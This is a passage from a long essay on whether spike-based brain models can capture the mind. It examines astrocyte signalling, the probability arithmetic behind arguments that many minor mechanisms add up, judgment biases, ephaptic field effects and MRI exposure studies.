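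A model does not have to represent every part of a mechanism, however. Sodium channels are part of how a neuron signals, yet an integrate-and-fire model replaces them with a threshold and a reset. Whether a model must represent a part depends on whether differences in the part's activity affect the mind in ways the rest of the model does not already include.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causal specificity*, propose a measure that helps with this. Suppose an experimenter sets a cause C to various values c and records the effect E. The specificity of the cause is

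Σ p(c) · p(e|c) · log₂[p(e|c) / p(e)]

summed over all values of c and e. This is the number of bits that the setting of C conveys about E. The switch on a radio has two positions, so it conveys at most one bit about what comes out of the speaker. A dial with sixteen equally likely stations, each with its own programme, conveys four. In these terms a regulating mechanism resembles the switch, or perhaps the volume control, and a mechanism that carries content resembles the dial. The result depends on how often each value of C occurs, as Griffiths and colleagues stress, so a chemical could have large effects in a laboratory dish and very low specificity in a healthy brain where its level hardly varies.

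### Three tests, and where the line blurs

One question these ideas suggest about any candidate mechanism is whether it varies from cell to cell. A process that differs between neighbouring synapses could carry the information that distinguishes a face from a teacup, whereas the temperature of the whole brain or the amount of sodium in the blood cannot, because each is a single number.

The mechanism must also be fast enough. People can recognise a new scene in a fraction of a second, so a process that takes a minute to change cannot carry the details of what they are seeing. It could still carry something that changes more slowly, such as a mood.

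The hardest question is whether a mechanism carries information that spikes do not. If it only follows the spikes, a model can calculate it from them or leave it out. If it carries extra information that affects later firing, a model of spikes alone will make systematic errors. If the extra information doesn't affect firing, it can't affect behaviour through the neurons, and a person's reports would provide no evidence that it mattered to experience.

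A mechanism that fails these tests may still belong in the model, as adenosine does if it makes people feel sleepy. Herd can accept this because simulating such slow, general effects takes very little computation.

Some molecules also do more than one job. ATP, for example, is both a fuel and a signal. It therefore makes more sense to apply the tests to each job than to the molecule as a whole. A model might treat the ATP level inside neurons as constant and still need to track the ATP that cells release as a signal.

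### Glial cells

Glia are a good case for the tests because they include cells that once seemed to do only maintenance. Astrocytes are mostly electrically silent, and they remove excess potassium and take up used neurotransmitter, which is clearly regulation. But a single human astrocyte also covers 270,000 to 2 million synapses, according to *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, and has receptors for the neurotransmitters released there.

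Glial calcium signals are slow. A spike lasts a few milliseconds, while *Calcium signaling in astrocytes and gliotransmitter release* reports that astrocyte calcium events last from several hundred milliseconds to a few seconds. AI Impacts' *Glial Signaling*, an older estimate, cites an experiment on the rat retina in which calcium waves travelled at about 14 micrometres per second, roughly a million times slower than spikes. The largest waves were 400 micrometres across, so they would have taken about 14 seconds to spread from centre to edge. Neurons and glia are about equally numerous, and most of the brain's energy goes to neural signalling. AI Impacts concluded that glia might increase the brain's signalling capacity by a small factor, but acknowledged that faster glial signals might still be discovered.

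Many slow signals can together carry as much information as one fast signal. If an astrocyte had a thousand regions that each sent an independent yes-or-no signal every second, it could convey a thousand bits per second. That is also the most a neuron could convey if it either fired or stayed silent in each millisecond. Estimating the capacity of glia therefore requires knowing how many parts of an astrocyte signal independently, as well as how fast they signal.

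There is evidence that different parts of an astrocyte carry different content. *Complementary encoding of spatial information in hippocampal astrocytes* reports recordings from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, while animals moved through a virtual environment. Calcium in the astrocytes indicated where the animal was, and separate regions of one astrocyte could respond to separate places. Astrocyte and neuron signals together gave significantly more information about position than neuron signals alone. This seems to pass the test of carrying content that spikes do not, but the comparison covered only the recorded neurons. An astrocyte that gathers signals from many other neurons would add information to such a recording even if those neurons' spikes already carried all of it.

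Experiments that interfere with astrocytes are more informative about what their signals do. Many have used mice that lack IP3R2, a channel through which astrocytes release stored calcium. Without it, the large calcium rises in the body of the cell almost disappear. Agulhon, Fiacco and McCarthy (2010) found that neither removing the channel nor artificially raising astrocyte calcium affected the strength of hippocampal synapses or how they adapted with use. Petravicz, Boyt and McCarthy (2014) found that mice without the channel in their astrocytes behaved largely normally across a range of tests. This is some of the best evidence for Herd's view, but it is weaker than it first appeared. Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) found that many calcium signals persist in the fine branches of these astrocytes, the parts closest to the synapses.

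Three studies published in Science in May 2025 found much larger effects. Lefton and colleagues studied norepinephrine, which the brain releases in moments of alertness and which weakens certain synapses in mice. They found that this weakening depends on the astrocytes' receptors for norepinephrine and on the astrocytes' calcium, but not on the neurons' own receptors. The astrocytes' response produces adenosine, which reduces the release of neurotransmitter. Neuroscientists had assumed that norepinephrine acted on the neurons directly.

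Chen and colleagues found a similar pathway in young zebrafish that stop swimming when they make no progress. Norepinephrine makes the fish's astrocyte-like cells release ATP, which turns into adenosine outside the cells and acts on neurons that suppress swimming. In fruit flies, Guttenplan and colleagues showed that a chemical related to norepinephrine controls whether astrocytes respond to other neurotransmitters, and that interfering with this control changes circuit activity and the flies' behaviour.

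In the zebrafish, the circuit that makes the animal give up after repeated failure includes cells that aren't neurons. Giving up is a useful computation, so this arguably meets Harth's standard, and it counts against the claim that spikes alone govern the mind. It weakens Herd's broader position much less. In the mice and the fish, the astrocytes adjust the strength of synapses or switch the animal from one state to another, which is closer to a volume control than to a tuning dial. Byrnes takes a similar view of the brain in general. He thinks it runs an algorithm that people could understand and rewrite, and he accepts that astrocytes, dendritic spikes and gene expression may be part of it.

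How much detail the astrocytes would need in a simulation is still unclear. *Information Transmission in a Neuron-Astrocyte Coupled Model* simulates two neurons and one astrocyte. The astrocyte made bursts of spikes more likely but did not change the conditions under which information passed from one neuron to the other, though two neurons are far too few to represent a brain circuit. A participant in a discussion at Asimov Press said that basically no computational brain models simulate glia, and that data on glia are even scarcer than data on neurons. That leaves little basis for saying whether a model could use one slow variable for each small region of tissue or would have to track the separate calcium signals inside every astrocyte.

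## Whether many small probabilities add up to a large one

McLean's hits-based argument needs only one mechanism on his list to matter, so it doesn't depend on what astrocytes turn out to do. Simple arithmetic shows what this claim about probability requires.

The claim that "all these mechanisms must add up" could mean two things. McLean's hits-based argument is that at least one mechanism matters a great deal. A cumulative argument would be that no single mechanism matters much, but together their tiny effects make a simple model badly wrong. The cumulative argument fits better with generative entrenchment and needs different mathematics.

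Nobody has measured the probability that any candidate mechanism matters, and neither McLean nor Herd offered a figure. The probabilities and error sizes given to brain mechanisms below are illustrative and are meant only to show how the reasoning works.

### Where "hits-based" comes from

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy coined the phrase, according to *Donating like a startup investor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Karnofsky (2016) explained the idea in *Hits-based giving*. He suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for much of the good done and make up for a large number of failures. He compared it to venture capital and noted some overlap with Paul Graham's 2012 essay *Black Swan Farming*.

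Karnofsky reasons in terms of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. In his example, one grant of $1 million would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. Another $1 million grant would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so he would call them equally promising.

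McLean borrows Karnofsky's idea of many long shots, but uses it to argue that practical computational functionalism is *probably* wrong. A large payoff can justify Karnofsky in backing a grant that he expects to fail, but it cannot make McLean's claim more probable. McLean needs the chance that at least one mechanism matters to be above 50%. Karnofsky's reasoning would suit someone deciding whether to replace their brain with a simulation. A 20% chance of losing their experience would be a good reason to refuse, even though the simulation would probably be fine.

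### If the candidates are independent

Suppose there are n candidates, each has probability p of mattering, and whether one matters has no bearing on the others. The chance that a given candidate doesn't matter is 1 − p, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one matters is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 candidates at 5% each, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 10 candidates at 2% each, it is only 18%. Both descriptions fit "many mechanisms, each of them tenuous", but only one supports McLean's conclusion. The total is very sensitive to both numbers:

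| Chance that each candidate matters | 10 candidates | 20 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

McLean's list has about nine entries, including the paths of neurotransmitters, bacteria and mitochondria. If the nine are independent, each needs a probability of about 7.4% for the chance that at least one is relevant to exceed 50%. McLean called the combined chance "quite high", and if that means 80%, each needs about 16%. Neither probability is negligible, especially if a mechanism has to meet Harth's standard of playing a major computational role.

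The candidates need not be equally likely to matter. The chance that none matters is the product of the separate chances that each doesn't. If one candidate had a 30% chance of mattering and the other eight had 1% each, the chance that at least one matters would be about 35%, most of it from the strong candidate. The length of the list would make little difference, and it would make sense to study that one mechanism.

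### What the candidates have in common

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each mechanism's relevance is independent of the others'. Whether ATP matters and whether heat matters both depend partly on how well the brain's redundancy absorbs small disturbances, and partly on whether spikes carry everything about experience that a model needs.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that spiking suffices, in which case no candidate matters. In the remaining 20%, each of 20 candidates matters with probability 25%, independently of the others. Each candidate still has a 5% chance overall, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. But the chance that at least one matters is now

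0.2 × (1 − 0.75²⁰) ≈ 0.2

or about 20%, where the independent calculation gave 64%. Adding candidates doesn't help, because even a thousand of them could not push the total above the 20% chance that spiking falls short.

McLean would presumably reject the 80%. If we start from even odds that spiking suffices, and give each candidate a 10% chance of mattering if it doesn't, each candidate again has a 5% chance overall, and the chance that at least one matters is 44%. So the answer depends heavily on how plausible the neuron doctrine seemed before considering the list, even though the list was meant to help judge that plausibility.

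A person could check which calculation is closer to their own view by imagining they had learned that fluctuations in ATP do shape experience. If the candidates were independent, the chance that glia also shape experience would stay at 5%, but if they all depended on whether spiking suffices, it would rise to 25%. Most people would surely raise their estimate for glia, which means they don't regard the candidates as independent.

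McLean's evolutionary argument also implies that the candidate mechanisms aren't independent. If natural selection tangled the brain's levels together, many mechanisms probably matter, and if it didn't, perhaps none do. Accepting the argument should raise the probability of each candidate, and so the probability that at least one matters. But anyone who accepts it can't then treat the candidates as independent, unlikely possibilities and multiply their probabilities.

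If we assume nothing about how the candidates depend on each other, the chance that at least one matters can be anywhere from the largest single probability to the sum of them all, capped at 100%. For 20 candidates at 5% each, the range is 5% to 100%, which is too wide to be useful. For 10 candidates at 2% each, it is 2% to 20%, so the hits-based argument fails however the candidates depend on each other.

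The probability that at least one candidate mechanism matters equals the sum of the individual probabilities only if no two candidates can both matter. A person might believe this if they were sure that exactly one extra mechanism produces experience but didn't know which. It would be an odd view for McLean, who thinks the mechanisms are entangled.

### How many mechanisms there are

The formula also needs a value for n, the number of candidate mechanisms, but biology doesn't determine how to count them. McLean's discussion of ATP describes four routes by which it might affect firing. If ATP counts as one candidate at 5%, the chance that it matters is 5%. If the same four routes count as separate candidates at 5% each, the chance that at least one matters is 18.5%.

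Splitting one entry into many can make almost anything look nearly certain. For example, "ion channel densities" could be a single entry, or it could be split by gene, and the human genome contains well over a hundred genes for voltage-gated channels alone. If 100 of these genes each had an independent 5% chance of mattering, the chance that at least one matters would be over 99%.

A consistent estimate has to assign each possibility a lower probability as the list gets longer. If the probability for ATP as a whole is 5%, and its four routes are independent and equally likely, the probability for each route should be about 1.3%. Splitting ATP into routes can't justify the 5% itself, but evidence about a particular route could, such as a measurement of how much adenosine changes firing in a healthy brain.

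Counting can also make the total too low. A sceptic who groups everything except spikes under "background chemistry" and gives it 5% has also chosen a convenient unit. Any list also leaves out undiscovered mechanisms, which belong in the total. The counting problem is therefore a reason to distrust any total that comes mainly from the number of entries, but it isn't a reason to think McLean's total is too high.

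### What "mattering" has to include

McLean's conclusion requires a mechanism that affects experience and can't be summarized in a model that a computer on Earth could run. A mechanism might alter some spikes without altering experience, or it might alter experience but be easy to add to a model.

Suppose that each of 20 independent candidates has a 5% chance of mattering to experience. The chance that at least one matters is then 64%. If only 30% of the mechanisms that matter cannot be summarized simply, each candidate has a 1.5% chance of meeting both conditions, and the chance that at least one does is 26%. A further condition that halved each candidate's chance would lower the total to 14%. A definition of relevance that left these last two conditions unclear would therefore create an uncertainty of about 4 percentage points for a single candidate, but 50 for the whole list.

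The conditions may all depend on how far McLean's regress continues. If it continues down to the molecules, most of the mechanisms that matter probably take a lot of computation to model, and if it stops early, most of them may take little. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all the mechanisms that matter take a lot of computation and a 70% chance that none do. The chance that at least one such mechanism matters is then 30% of 64%, or 19%.

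McLean did say that one of the mechanisms would matter "in a relevant way", so he may have meant to include these conditions. If so, applying the reduction again would count them twice. But a 5% chance that a mechanism affects experience in a way no practical model could include is a much stronger claim than a 5% chance that it affects experience in some way.

### What a record of failures shows

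Neuroscientists have already investigated some of the candidate mechanisms, and Herd's 23 years of considering such proposals are also a kind of evidence. How much one candidate's failure should lower the total probability again depends on what the candidates have in common.

Researchers might conclusively rule out ten of the 20 candidates, each of which started with a 5% chance of mattering. If the candidates are independent, the other ten still have a 5% chance each, and the chance that at least one matters falls from 64% to 40% only because fewer are left. If they instead depend on the shared question of whether spiking suffices, with an 80% chance at the outset that it does, ruling out each candidate is also evidence that spiking suffices. If spiking fell short, the probability of ruling out all ten would be only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that spiking falls short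 drops from 20% to 1.4%, and the chance that any of the remaining ten matters is about 1.3%.

Real tests are rarely conclusive. If each test had a 50% chance of detecting a mechanism that mattered, ten negative results would lower the total in the shared case from 20% to about 6%. The early experiments on mice lacking an astrocyte calcium channel were imperfect in this way. It is also unclear how thoroughly anyone tested the proposals Herd considered, or how many of them are on McLean's list. Herd's record should lower the estimate, but not by as much as ten conclusive negative results would.

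A long search can have a strange effect on the searcher. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, discuss how the chance of success on the next try can rise while the chance of ever succeeding falls. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* gives the formula for a document that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. After n empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk at all is

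(8 − n) / (10 − n)

Two extra drawers, permanently locked, can represent the 20% chance that the document is not in any of the eight real drawers. The chance of finding it falls from 80% to 67% after four empty drawers and to 33% after seven. But the chance that the next drawer contains it rises from 10% at the start to 33% for the last drawer.

Someone convinced that a single hidden mechanism explains experience could, in the same way, rightly become more hopeful about each new proposal while the whole project became less promising. The desk is a poor model of McLean's argument in one respect, because the document can be in only one drawer, whereas several mechanisms can matter at once. In the calculation with the shared question, failures lower the next candidate's chance as well as the whole project's.

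### Many small errors together

The cumulative argument does not require any single mechanism to have a large effect. Suppose a simple model leaves out 100 mechanisms, and each omission causes an error of about 0.1% in a neuron's predicted firing rate. The combined error depends on whether the separate errors tend to be in the same direction.

If they are independent and equally likely to push the rate up or down, many of them cancel. The typical size of the total then grows with the square root of their number:

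0.1% × √100 = 1%

If they all push the same way, nothing cancels and the total grows in proportion to their number:

0.1% × 100 = 10%

A slight tendency to agree makes a surprising difference. For n errors of typical size e, where every pair has correlation r, the typical total is

e × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

If 100 errors of 0.1% each have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, their total is typically about 3.3%, compared with 1% if they were independent. Mechanisms in the brain share causes, such as temperature and energy supply, so some correlation between their errors seems likely.

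Errors that all push in the same direction add up fastest, but they are often the easiest to correct. If the omissions made every neuron in a model fire 10% too fast, a modeller could compare the model with recordings and raise the firing thresholds, without knowing which mechanisms were responsible. Independent errors are harder to remove but may matter less. If a brain region represents something by the average activity of 10,000 neurons, and each neuron has an independent error of 1%, the error in the average is about 0.01%. Errors that many neurons share but that change with circumstances would be more troublesome, because no fixed adjustment would remove them.

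These sums also assume that errors simply add. In a system with feedback, an error can shrink as the system corrects itself, or grow until the model and the brain are doing different things. Such growth wouldn't necessarily prove McLean right, since random noise inside the brain would have the same effect. Byrnes gave the example of a grandfather clock. Noise in the pendulum changes the clock's speed, but the second hand still moves 60 times faster than the minute hand because the gears fix that ratio. An accumulated error is a serious problem for a simple model if it stops the model from reproducing something the brain does as reliably as the clock keeps that ratio.

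Failed experiments count less against the cumulative argument than against the hits-based argument. A researcher who blocked the 100 mechanisms one at a time would see firing change by 0.1% each time, probably too little to detect, and might report 100 negative results. Blocking them all together might change firing by 10%. The better test is to build a model without any of them and see how well it predicts the behaviour of real neurons.

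### How people judge such chances

People are bad at combining probabilities even when they are told what each one is. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a combination of events. Participants underestimated the chance that at least one of several events would happen and overestimated the chance that all of them would.

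*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes a bet on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, replacing the marble each time. The chance of winning is 52%, but people preferred a simple bet with a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people starting from the 10% and not adjusting far enough upwards. They thought people would underestimate the risk of failure in complex systems, such as nuclear reactors and the human body, for the same reason. On this evidence, a reader who sees that each of McLean's candidates is unlikely may be too quick to dismiss the whole list.

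Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, which it cannot be. The pattern suggested that they were averaging the two likelihoods. Someone who did this with McLean's list would think it less likely that at least one candidate is relevant each time a weak candidate was added, although adding a candidate can never lower that probability.

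But writing out a list can also make people too confident. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and found that "unpacking" a description into its parts raises its judged probability. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same effect in professionals when they gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. One group saw two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" a 50% chance on average. Another group saw three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, though together they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

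In another of their experiments, four groups of doctors each estimated the probability of a different outcome for a heart patient. The four outcomes were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they came to 164%. Redelmeier and colleagues compare the effect to a coastline, which gets longer as the map becomes more detailed.

Engineers meet the same counting problem in fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that won't start. People thought a branch more important when they saw it as two branches. They were also quite insensitive to what the tree left out. This supports McLean's case, since people may give too little weight to mechanisms missing from his list.

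Listing doesn't always inflate a judgment. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (2001), Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski asked 162 students questions such as how likely a girl who loved her stuffed animals was to hate some types of pet. Naming a typical example, such as tarantulas, made no clear difference. Naming an atypical one, such as horses, lowered the average estimate from 56 to 45 out of 100. McLean may have made his list less persuasive by mentioning bacteria. Still, *Support Theory*'s main finding has held up in other settings. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) replicated it for estimates of carbon emissions from travel and calls it robust.

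The two main biases have opposite effects and arise at different stages. People underestimate the total when they combine probabilities intuitively, and using the formula corrects this. Unpacking inflates the individual probabilities, and when the formula combines them, these small errors produce a larger error in the total. If someone gives 20 independent candidates a probability of 5% each when 2.5% would be right, the calculated total is 64% instead of 40%. Someone who judges each entry on a long list separately and combines the probabilities correctly may therefore end up further from the truth than someone who guesses the total.

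Redelmeier and colleagues found one kind of question that avoided the inflation. They asked some medical students for the chance that the heart patient would survive the hospital stay, and others for the chance that he would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The corresponding question here is whether a model built from spikes would suffice. A person could answer that first, then check that the probabilities they give to fields, salts, heat and the rest are consistent with that answer.

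## What disturbing the brain's electric fields and salts shows

We don't have to set those probabilities by intuition alone for electric fields and salts, because disturbances of both are common. Herd cited external magnetic fields and imbalances of electrolytes, the salts dissolved in body fluids, as evidence that consciousness is robust. Patients lie in strong magnets every day, and low blood sodium is the most common electrolyte disorder in hospitals. People stay conscious in the magnets, but this is a poor test of the brain's own fields. They do lose consciousness when a salt imbalance is severe enough.

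### How neurons produce fields and respond to them

When a synapse lets positive ions into a dendrite, current flows along the inside of the cell, leaves through the membrane somewhere else and returns through the fluid outside. The fluid resists the current slightly, so its voltage differs from place to place. An electric field is the rate at which voltage changes with distance, given here in volts per metre (V/m), or equivalently millivolts per millimetre. One neuron's field is tiny, but pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, stand side by side with their long dendrites in parallel, so their fields add up when many of them receive input together. Scalp electrodes pick up the result as the EEG. Inside the brain, the fields are typically below 5 V/m.

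The field also acts back on the cells. The voltage across a membrane is the voltage inside minus the voltage outside:

Vm = Vi − Ve

If the voltage outside a neuron changes and the voltage inside does not follow it exactly, the membrane voltage shifts without a synapse. This is called ephaptic coupling. Angelique Arvanitaki introduced the term in the 1940s after showing that activity in one giant axon could affect another lying against it (Hunt and MacIver, *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, 2026).

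In cortical neurons the shift is usually less than half a millivolt, while the threshold for a spike is roughly 25 millivolts above the resting voltage. So a field of ordinary strength cannot make a resting neuron fire, but it can change when an active neuron fires. If synaptic input is raising a neuron's voltage by 10 millivolts over 100 milliseconds, an extra half millivolt from the field makes the neuron reach threshold 5 milliseconds early.

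Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, tested whether an electric field can affect neurons' firing without synapses. They placed up to 12 fine glass pipettes in and around single pyramidal neurons in slices of rat cortex, and blocked the synapses with drugs. A steady injected current made each neuron fire a few times per second. Adding an oscillating field made the spikes cluster in one part of the field's cycle but did not change their number.

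The team measured this clustering on a scale from 0, for spikes spread evenly over the cycle, to 1, for spikes all at the same point. When the field oscillated once per second, clustering rose from 0.046 at 0.74 V/m to 0.145 at 5.9 V/m. If the chance of a spike varies over the cycle like a cosine wave, 0.145 means that spikes are 29% more likely than average at the favoured moment and 29% less likely at the opposite one. For the weakest field, the figure is about 9%. Faster fields had less effect, and at 30 cycles per second the field had to reach about 5.6 V/m before the clustering was statistically significant.

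These effects are modest, but the brain may use timing differences of this size. In 2010, Ueli Rutishauser and colleagues found that spikes in the hippocampus were about 50% more closely tied to the local rhythm when people formed a memory than when they failed to. Fields in the rat slices changed the same measure by at least as much. A field also reaches many cells at once. When Anastassiou and colleagues recorded from four neighbouring neurons simultaneously, all four came to fire more often in the same part of the field's cycle, though they had no working synapses between them.

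A later paper from the same group, *Cell class-specific electric field entrainment of neural activity* (Lee, Kozalakis and colleagues, 2023), extended the finding to inhibitory neurons, adult mice and human cortex removed during surgery. Fields of only 1 to 2 V/m shifted the timing of spikes, again without changing their rate. Mouse pyramidal neurons followed both slow and fast fields, while inhibitory neurons, which fire faster, followed mainly fast ones. Human pyramidal neurons followed a field of 140 cycles per second best, although they fired only about seven or eight times per second. The strongest fields in these experiments, about 23 V/m, were well above what is typical in a living brain, but the weakest were not.

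### From slices to working brains

A neuron in a slice with blocked synapses has little else to respond to, but in a living brain, the voltage noise from a neuron's many inputs is much larger than half a millivolt. Shifman and Lewis (2017), in an abstract for the 26th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting, describe the usual view that ephaptic coupling is diffuse and nonspecific, and therefore negligible outside a few well-described circuits.

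One of those circuits is in the cerebellum, where some inhibitory axons wrap around the base of a Purkinje cell's axon in a dense tangle with almost no synapses. *Increased understanding of complex neuronal circuits in the cerebellar cortex* describes evidence that the tangle's electric field inhibits the Purkinje cell before synaptic signals arrive. The field acts quickly on a specific target, so a model that left it out would miss a real signal, but a modeller could represent it as one more inhibitory connection with almost no delay. Its bearing on experience is doubtful, since people born without a cerebellum are conscious.

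In the Scientific American article, Tam Hunt describes an experiment by Dominique Durand's laboratory on slow waves of activity in slices of mouse hippocampus. When the team cut a slice completely in two, the waves still crossed the gap, where there could be no synapses. The effect mostly disappeared once the halves were 400 micrometres apart. The reviewers were so surprised that they required the team to replicate the result twice before publication.

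*Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* reports a similar effect in cut slices of cortex, where the rhythm on one side of the cut influenced the rhythm on the other. Rotating one piece abolished the effect, as the physics predicts, because the fields of two groups of cells interact strongly only when the cells are parallel. To include this coupling, a model must therefore represent the positions and orientations of neurons as well as their connections and spikes.

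These waves were very slow, however, and the best evidence about fields in a thinking animal is much less direct. *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* (Pinotsis and Miller, 2023) reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that had to remember one of six locations for three quarters of a second and then look towards it. Pinotsis and Miller fitted two models of neural activity to the recordings, one with an ephaptic term and one without. The ephaptic model did better for four of the six locations in one brain region, but for only two in another. They think it failed for the others because it overfitted large fluctuations.

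They also asked whether the field predicts neural activity better than the reverse. In one example the strength of prediction was 7.83 from field to activity and 0.04 in the other direction, and they concluded that the field guides the neurons. But they calculated the field from a model of the neural activity instead of measuring it separately, and the calculation blends the activity of neighbouring places. They then tested whether the field at some locations helped to predict activity at the next location along. A blended quantity would have an advantage in such a test even if it had no influence on the neurons. Showing that the field guides memory would require changing the field and seeing whether the memory changes.

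So fields almost certainly alter the timing of some spikes, and a model without them is not perfectly closed. But the effect does not seem hard to include, which favours Herd. Lee and colleagues reproduced their results by adding the outside field to the equations of detailed single-neuron models. In *Ephaptic entrainment in hybrid neuronal model*, Cunha, Corso and colleagues (2022) added an ephaptic term to a much simpler model of the integrate-and-fire type.

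### The theory that experience is the field

Johnjoe McFadden, a molecular geneticist, proposes that conscious experience is information in the brain's electromagnetic field. *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* calls his theory the leading one of its kind.

His argument in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (McFadden, 2020) starts from the unity of experience. A person who sees a face sees its colours, lines and movement together, although different groups of neurons process them. McFadden argues that neurons combine information only over time, as a logic gate does. A gate's inputs may already have changed by the time it produces its output, so no physical thing contains all the combined information at any one moment. By contrast, a field's value at each point depends on all the charges around it at once. He infers that only the field is unified in the way that experience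 is.

The theory has some attractive consequences. Fields add up only when neurons fire together, so McFadden predicts that experience should correlate more with synchrony than with firing rates. He cites a study of monkeys trained to report when a visual target vanished. Spikes in the first two visual areas did not correlate with what the monkeys perceived, but rhythms in the local voltage did. He can also explain why people find it hard to read and hold a conversation at once. On his account, there is only one field, so two conscious tasks interfere with each other in it. Habits such as riding a bicycle use neurons that are insensitive to the field and so don't interfere.

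In McFadden's theory, the field influences whether neurons that are close to firing will fire, and he identifies this influence with free will. He thinks natural selection would have made some circuits more sensitive to fields, where that helped, and shielded others. The ephaptic experiments matter to him because they show that this influence is physically possible.

The argument from unity has a weakness. At any instant, the electric field at a point has only a strength and a direction, which three numbers can describe. Those numbers depend on many neurons, but nobody could work out from them what each neuron was doing. McFadden compares the field to a broadcast that thousands of phones can receive anywhere. But a phone can recover the programme because the transmitter encodes it as a long sequence of changes over time, and he says integration over time is not enough.

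The short range of neurons' fields causes a further problem. McFadden estimates that a single neuron's field affects a region about 80 micrometres across, containing at most 200 or so neurons. He uses this to answer an objection about patients who have had the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain cut. In some tests, these patients seem to have two separate streams of consciousness, though they still have one field. McFadden replies that fields fade quickly, so chains of synchronised neurons have to relay the information across the brain, and the surgery cuts those chains. But if so, neurons do the long-distance unifying that was supposed to require a field.

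The monkey experiment also has a more ordinary explanation. Local voltage rhythms come largely from currents at synapses, so they could reflect signals arriving from other brain areas, and any model with synapses includes such signals.

Hunt cites an estimate that field effects travel through grey matter about 5,000 times faster than spikes. He cubes this figure to account for the brain's three dimensions and gets an information density up to 125 billion times that of synaptic firing, though he warns that this is only a potential density. Even so, he confuses how fast a signal travels with how much information it carries. A telegraph signal crosses a country almost instantly, but sending the message still takes as long as the operator needs to tap it out. Likewise, the brain's fields change only as fast as the currents that produce them, so their speed of travel adds no capacity.

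Hunt also writes that Lee and colleagues' work explains the fast coordination "required for consciousness". Lee and colleagues suggest that fields could coordinate neurons faster than synapses can, but they make no claim about consciousness. The proposal that fields are the main mechanism of consciousness comes from Hunt's own theoretical paper with the philosopher Mostyn Jones, *Fields or firings* (2023).

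If McFadden is right, both a simple neural model and the most detailed simulation possible would lack experience. He holds that no computer that computes solely through matter will ever be conscious, however complex it is. A simulated field is a set of numbers in a memory chip, not a field. His theory therefore gives no reason to add detail to a model, and is closer to Seth's example of a simulated rainstorm than to McLean's worry about missing mechanisms.

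### Gold foil and strong magnets

In 1951 Karl Lashley and colleagues tried to disturb the brain's electric fields by putting strips of gold foil and gold pins into the visual cortex of monkeys. They expected the metal to short-circuit any currents that vision depended on. The monkeys could still see, so the team concluded that such currents were not important. Hunt and MacIver say that this result put most neuroscientists off field theories for decades.

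MacIver (2022), in *Consciousness and inward electromagnetic field interactions*, argues that the experiment was misread. Fields permeate the whole tissue, so a little metal near the surface would have left most of them intact. The criticism is fair, because brain fluid already conducts electricity well and the foil would have distorted fields mainly nearby. The experiment counts against a theory in which vision needs one precise, unbroken pattern of current across the cortex, but it provides little evidence about fields that act over a fraction of a millimetre.

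Magnetic resonance scanners expose the whole head to a magnetic field. In hospital scanners it is usually 1.5 or 3 tesla, tens of thousands of times stronger than the Earth's, and research scanners go much higher. In *10.5 T MRI static field effects on human cognitive, vestibular, and physiological function* (2020), Andrea Grant and colleagues tested 29 people before, during and after exposure to a 10.5-tesla magnet. Nobody lost consciousness, and 73 of 79 comparisons showed no change or a small improvement. The exceptions included lower scores on a test of executive function later the same day and more spontaneous eye movements inside the magnet. More people noticed a metallic taste than in earlier studies at 7 and 9.4 tesla.

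People often feel dizzy in such magnets. Dale Roberts and colleagues, in *MRI magnetic field stimulates rotational sensors of the brain* (2011), found that healthy people lying still in a 7-tesla scanner made the slow, drifting eye movements of someone who is turning. Two patients whose balance organs did not work made no such movements. The researchers propose that the magnet pushes on the electric current flowing through the fluid of the inner ear. So a strong magnetic field does change experience, but through a sense organ that sends the brain ordinary neural signals.

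This evidence rules out very little about the brain's own electric fields. A steady magnetic field pushes only on moving charges, and ions in brain fluid drift very slowly. A 10.5-tesla magnet pushes an ion moving at one micrometre per second as hard as an electric field of about 0.00001 V/m would. That field is at least ten thousand times weaker than the fields known to affect neurons.

A changing magnetic field does create an electric field. Around the edge of a circular region of radius r, its strength is

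E = (r/2) × (rate of change of the magnetic field)

When a head with a radius of 7 centimetres moves into a magnet and the magnetic field through it changes by 1 tesla per second, the induced electric field is about 0.035 volts per metre, which is still very weak. During imaging, the scanner also switches smaller magnetic fields on and off. This can induce electric fields of several volts per metre, but they alternate much faster than most brain rhythms.

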